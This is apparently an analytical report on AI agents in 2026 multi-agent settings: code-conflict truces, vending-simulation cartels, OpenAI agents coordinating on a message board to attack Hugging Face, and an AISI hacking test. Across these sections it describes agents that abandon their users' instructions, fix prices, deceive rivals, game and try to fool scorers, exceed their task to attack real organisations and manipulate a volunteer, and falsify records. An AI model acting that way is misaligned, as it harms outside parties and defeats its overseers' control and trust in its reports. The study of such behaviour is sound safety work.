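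Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted them by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one of the three agents locked the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes.

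In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that the models behaved differently partly because some more consistently considered what the other agents wanted and how they would react. The two older models repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating.

The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. On a system that people were using, such action could do damage before the agents made peace.

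Agents also made some truces without consulting their users. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. One agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. As with the conditional commitments in the game of chicken, a rule that all sides accepted prevented a clash, but here the agents made the rule themselves and settled a question their users might have wanted to decide.

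### Rival vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests how AI agents run businesses. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place and can email each other, trade and send money.

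According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in an early round and recruited all three of its competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Such agreements can be fragile. In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

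The cut lowered Sol's margin only from 65 cents to 64. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). At equal prices, each of the three sellers would expect about a third of the sales, so a seller that undercuts by a cent can nearly triple its profit until the others respond. The agreement had no penalty for breaking it, so the sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. The number of cartels that agents form is therefore a poor measure of how much their customers overpay.

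Sol finished this round first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead report that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the competition. TechFeed attributes that figure to five runs in which Opus 5 had no competitors, so it is not evidence that collusion is profitable.

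### How often each model formed cartels

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs is a small sample, the lab also gives results from its other, internal business simulations. The table combines these results with what Andon Labs and others report about earlier and later models.

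| Model | In Vending-Bench Arena | In other simulations by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel of four sellers | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Initiated every cartel in five runs | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an invitation in five runs | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | – |

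The difference between 9 and 4 out of 12 is suggestive but not conclusive. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities, because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Even allowing for this, it sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

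Fable 5 colluded but still finished behind both rivals in the Arena. It also recognised what it was doing. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later considered offering a competitor a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety tests* describes another case, in which Fable 5 wrote to a rival that it would not join any price-fixing agreement while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Anyone who read only the emails would have concluded that Fable 5 had refused to join a cartel. A human seller who did the same would probably not have broken the law.

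### Did one kind of training cause it?

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that tried to exploit it had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the earlier models' lying, forming illegal cartels, threatening rivals and refusing refunds disappeared in Opus 4.8.

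Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the lying or power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models, but it still fixed prices and divided up markets. In one run, it agreed to a cartel, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had held. It also often threatened other agents with a price war if they did not return to the agreed price.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Anthropic's explanation refers to Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs its business without competing models, so it has nobody to form a cartel with. A model can therefore behave well in that test and still collude in the Arena. The evidence fits the view that the training made Claude more dishonest, and perhaps more prone to collude. But price-fixing continued without the training, so the training cannot be its only cause. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may also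 differ in other ways, so to measure the training's effect, Anthropic would need to compare two models that differ only in that training.

Removing the training also made the model worse at dealing with suppliers. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted prices about twice as high from real ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of the system card, that removing the training can't be the long-term solution, because an agent needs to understand dishonest tactics without using them. He also suspects that the change made Opus 4.8 easier to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in what it reads.

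Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without making the model less ethical. Fable 5 followed within weeks and colluded more. It is unclear whether Fable 5 received any of this training.

Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the same model made peace in 98% of its conflicts over code and formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations. These results are compatible because, to make either a truce or a cartel, an agent has to work out what the others want, contact them and propose something that suits them all. Training that makes agents better at settling conflicts could therefore also make them better at colluding, unless it teaches them to consider the people outside the agreement.

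Penalising cartels during training may not stop them. Anderson warns that if one model grades another for bad behaviour, the graded model has an incentive to collude more subtly, or even with the grader, as long as collusion earns a high reward.

### Agents that suspect a game

All these agents traded simulated goods for simulated money, and they often seem to have known it. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 is often aware that it is in a simulation, and that this sometimes led it towards collusion and sometimes away from it. Once it went ahead with a cartel after reasoning that the simulation allowed messages to competitors and did not list price coordination as an offence. Another time it declined because collusion was probably against the rules. When it behaved well, it seemed to act more from fear of the consequences than from ethics. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had turned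 down collusion because it considered honesty more important than short-term profit.

Mowshowitz argues that a model in Vending-Bench will almost certainly notice that it is being tested. It may then treat lying to a supplier as part of the game, as players do in the board game Diplomacy. He would play to win himself. On this view, cartels in the Arena are weak evidence of what a model would do to real customers. But good behaviour is also weak evidence, since a model may behave well only because it suspects that somebody is grading it.

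Awareness of the simulation does not fully explain Fable 5's behaviour. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although the fraud would have harmed no real person either. The lab speculates that Fable 5 decides what to refuse based on how easily others could detect an offence, not how much harm it does. Price-matching and mild deception are harder to detect than outright fraud.

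A model may also mistake a real market for a simulated one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time when the UK AI Security Institute asked it to tell records of real use from artificial copies of the same tasks. An agent that colludes only when it believes the market is simulated could therefore still collude in a real one.

The instructions also matter. The simulation rewards only money, and for Mythos Preview the Arena's prompt also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page on the lab's role in Anthropic's system cards. Real businesses also want profit, but most would tell an agent to obey the law, and none has to threaten to shut its agent down for earning less than competitors. In the academic experiments, small changes in wording raised or lowered prices, so the cartel rates may apply only to prompts like the Arena's.

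Most of the evidence concerns Claude models, because Anthropic tested only its own models and Andon Labs has examined Claude most closely. Findings about one model generalise poorly to others, even within a company. In Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to join a cartel, while its GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one itself.

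## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents at once, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed study of how the group behaved. It uses about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The table combines their timeline with the one in OpenAI's technical report.

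| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents leave notes for one another on an internal service that they share |
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the service after an outage, which erases the notes |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent gains access to Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
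| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced unusual network activity to agents using the earlier message board, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant the messages were.

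About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The total of 1,200 agents includes any that used the board between 8 and 13 July. They were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI was testing. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack joined in.

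### An attack to learn about a check that did not exist

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden string of characters. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness doesn't give access to the string. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these tasks.

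Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right string for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the software that marks the answers, would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how that scorer worked.

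The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
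| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Early accounts, including Anderson's, had assumed that the agents simply wanted the answers.

### How the agents divided the work

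The agent that started the board asked for ideas about its impossible task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget for running joined the board, and the first agent handed over its notes. The new agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned each participant a part of it.

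The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate followed the example of another agent that had faced a similar problem, announcing a countdown and replacing the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

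The rules often failed, too. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. Another asked everyone to wait, then found that somebody had changed its work anyway. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A signature proves who wrote a message, but it does not bind the writer to keep the promises in it.

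Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But they did not see the group find a general way to fool the scorer, and they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so whatever its experiment revealed about the scoring could help only the other agents. The coordinator told some agents to act as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

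The recruiters were sometimes insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would probably make it fail, then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent told the reluctant one that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead. A different agent, which had a very large budget left, also hesitated before agreeing. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs in such experiments.

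The theory of repeated games cannot explain this behaviour if each agent cares only about its own score. In that theory, players cooperate now because others will reward them later, but an agent that ends its run has no later rounds. Wijk and colleagues also found few explicit trades and noticed no agents that took the group's help while leaving the shared work to others.

However, many of the volunteers gave up very little. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its task, and an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By ending its run for the experiment, the agent would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 3. It would volunteer even if it valued another agent's success only 1% as much as its own. Agents with more to lose were sometimes less willing. The agent that first proposed gathering information after submission cancelled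 its own attempt minutes before the end because it judged the risk to its task too high.

### Agents that hesitated

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that its instructions did not cover attacking external systems, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious. Another stayed in the attack but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Peers could also restrain an agent as well as encourage it. A third agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent first. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent dropped the plan.

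No agent tried to alert a human. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

### The limits of the inquiry

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would study and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

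OpenAI could also remove any information that was not public. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they note. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased the rest. They took no payment, but acknowledge that when deciding how to write and edit their findings, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

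Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, which makes it a poor choice if models tend to cover for their copies. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. At least 96 transcripts also contain records the agents had falsified, though the investigators found this only in small tests.

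The message counts are fairly reliable despite these limits, because they come from text searches. The findings about the number of attackers and their motives are less reliable, because they depend on how Sol classified the transcripts.

### Why did so many agents join?

One possible explanation is that copies of a model with the same aim act almost as a single agent, so that helping a copy is as good as helping oneself. The agents did think alike. Other agents had set up a separate message board about five hours before the main one was created. Two agents invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently independently. Agents also understood very short messages from agents they didn't know, perhaps because they shared a model and had similar tasks.

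But a single agent would not need to press itself to keep a promise, and it would not refuse to join its own attack. The timing also suggests that messages influenced the agents. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack until one of them confirmed a breakthrough, and participation then rose quickly to over 90%. The agents' similarity may explain why they reacted in the same way, but news from the board triggered the reaction.

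The behaviour may therefore have spread through messages. Anderson argues that it spread because each agent could point to what its peers were doing. Groups of models also led one another astray in Anthropic's voting test. However, the messages also contained useful information, so an agent that wanted to learn about the scorer had a reason to join even if it did not care what its peers did. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents there may have been easier to persuade than most.

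Training is another possible cause. Developers train models to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a larger task for a lead agent called an orchestrator. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making the agents defer to one another. It would explain why so many accepted assignments from an agent they knew nothing about, but less well why others bargained, delayed or joined without an assignment. Only 25 of the 100 agents gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

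The research model may also have learned about message boards directly. OpenAI says it trained this model while the first board existed. If notes from other agents helped the model with its training tasks, training would have rewarded it for looking for them. This would be a separate cause from subagent training, so removing one would not remove the other.

Finally, the explanation with the least support is that the agents cooperated because they are similar. In theory, an agent can cooperate because it expects its copies to choose as it does. The agents whose reasoning the investigators quote talk about peers, fairness and the collective, and none argues that its copies will cooperate only if it does. Agents may still act on such reasoning without writing it down.

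The evidence best fits a combination of two causes. Agents with the same training and often the same kind of impossible task were inclined to seek and give help, and they learned from the board where to direct their efforts. How much each cause contributed is unknown.

### How to separate the explanations

Developers could test the explanations by rerunning similar tasks in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time.

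| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies act as one agent | Remove every way to communicate | Many agents still choose the same target |
| Behaviour spreads by example | Share the technical findings, but hide that other agents are using them | Fewer agents join |
| Subagent training | Compare two models that differ only in this training | The model without it ignores most assignments |
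| Experience of the first board | Compare models trained with and without notes from other agents | The model without such notes seldom looks for other agents |
| Cooperation based on similarity | Tell agents that the others run on a different model | Fewer agents help |

OpenAI could also use its existing records to compare agents that used the board with agents that never found it. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board, so they had no comparison group. If agents that never found it also tried to break into Hugging Face, the board contributed less to the behaviour than it appears from the figures. One hint of this comes from May, when agents were only beginning to find one another's notes. An agent in a training run that month used somebody else's Hugging Face login to search for a file it needed.

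### Agents that left help for other runs

A second case came from a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious incident, an agent invented several people and used them to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

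The agents worked in separate runs, but one left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent made its account details public for this purpose.

This coordination was much smaller in scale than at OpenAI, but it suggests the behaviour is not unique to one company's training. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models as subagents, though this is unconfirmed. If it does, that training could explain both cases. He would find that less worrying than if models had learned from training on hard tasks in general that recruiting other agents is a good strategy.

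The case also shows a problem with counting runs, which are not independent if one agent uses what another has left behind. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included an action outside the task, but the rate could be very different in a test where every agent starts without such help.

AISI interprets the case cautiously. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task, but agents also went beyond the task in some runs without this error. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It found no evidence of lasting harm and planned to have METR review the case independently.

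### Failures that happen together

Anderson concludes from these cases that if a situation makes one copy of a model misbehave, it will probably affect other copies in the same way, so a whole group may start misbehaving at once. The agents in both groups were trying to pass a test, and they misbehaved in a particular situation. Neither group seems to have been secretly pursuing the same harmful goal everywhere, which is what many discussions of AI risk focus on.

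He says this could happen if agents pass a harmful idea to one another, or if many of them encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website. As with the 30 agents that shared a computer system, testing one agent at a time would not reveal the danger.

Anderson concludes that developers cannot show that a model is safe just by showing that it has no consistent goal across situations. He also argues, more speculatively, that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal seldom needs help. The evidence from July is mixed. Most of the 100 agents wanted shared infrastructure or login details, which would be useful for many purposes, but the group kept trying to pass its test and does not seem to have developed a larger goal.

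There are also reasons not to generalise too far. Many of the agents had the same kind of impossible task, so some of the correlation came from the test rather than the model. OpenAI stresses that its agents ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than copies that deliberately wait for a chance to act together. He also reports that a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to limit for now.

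OpenAI has concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A failure of alignment here means that the models pursued aims their developer did not intend. OpenAI's August plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, as well as checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Solvable tasks would remove one common reason for agents to seek out other agents, but agents would still be able to cooperate.

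### Was it collusion?

Anderson uses the word "colluding" for both incidents. The agents' behavior fits the definition used above for markets and auctions, since they harmed an outside company and defeated the purpose of a test that required them to work alone. The collusion was explicit, because they exchanged messages and agreed on plans.

The agents' conduct does not fit economists' stricter definition of collusion, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment. Unlike sellers in a cartel, the agents on the board had little to gain by defecting, since one agent passing did not prevent another from passing. The investigators describe persuasion but no system of punishment. The agents were also hiding from a scorer they imagined and from automatic security checks, and they seldom wrote about hiding from people.

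Calling the agents' behavior "collusion" affects which remedies seem promising. Designers can break up a cartel by giving each member more to gain from defecting, but this would do little to stop agents that help one another without reward. Banning all communication would be effective, but developers want agents to work together on large tasks, and OpenAI does not regard messages between agents as a problem in themselves. If the copies acted as one agent, "collusion" would be misleading, because it implies separate parties that a developer could set against each other.
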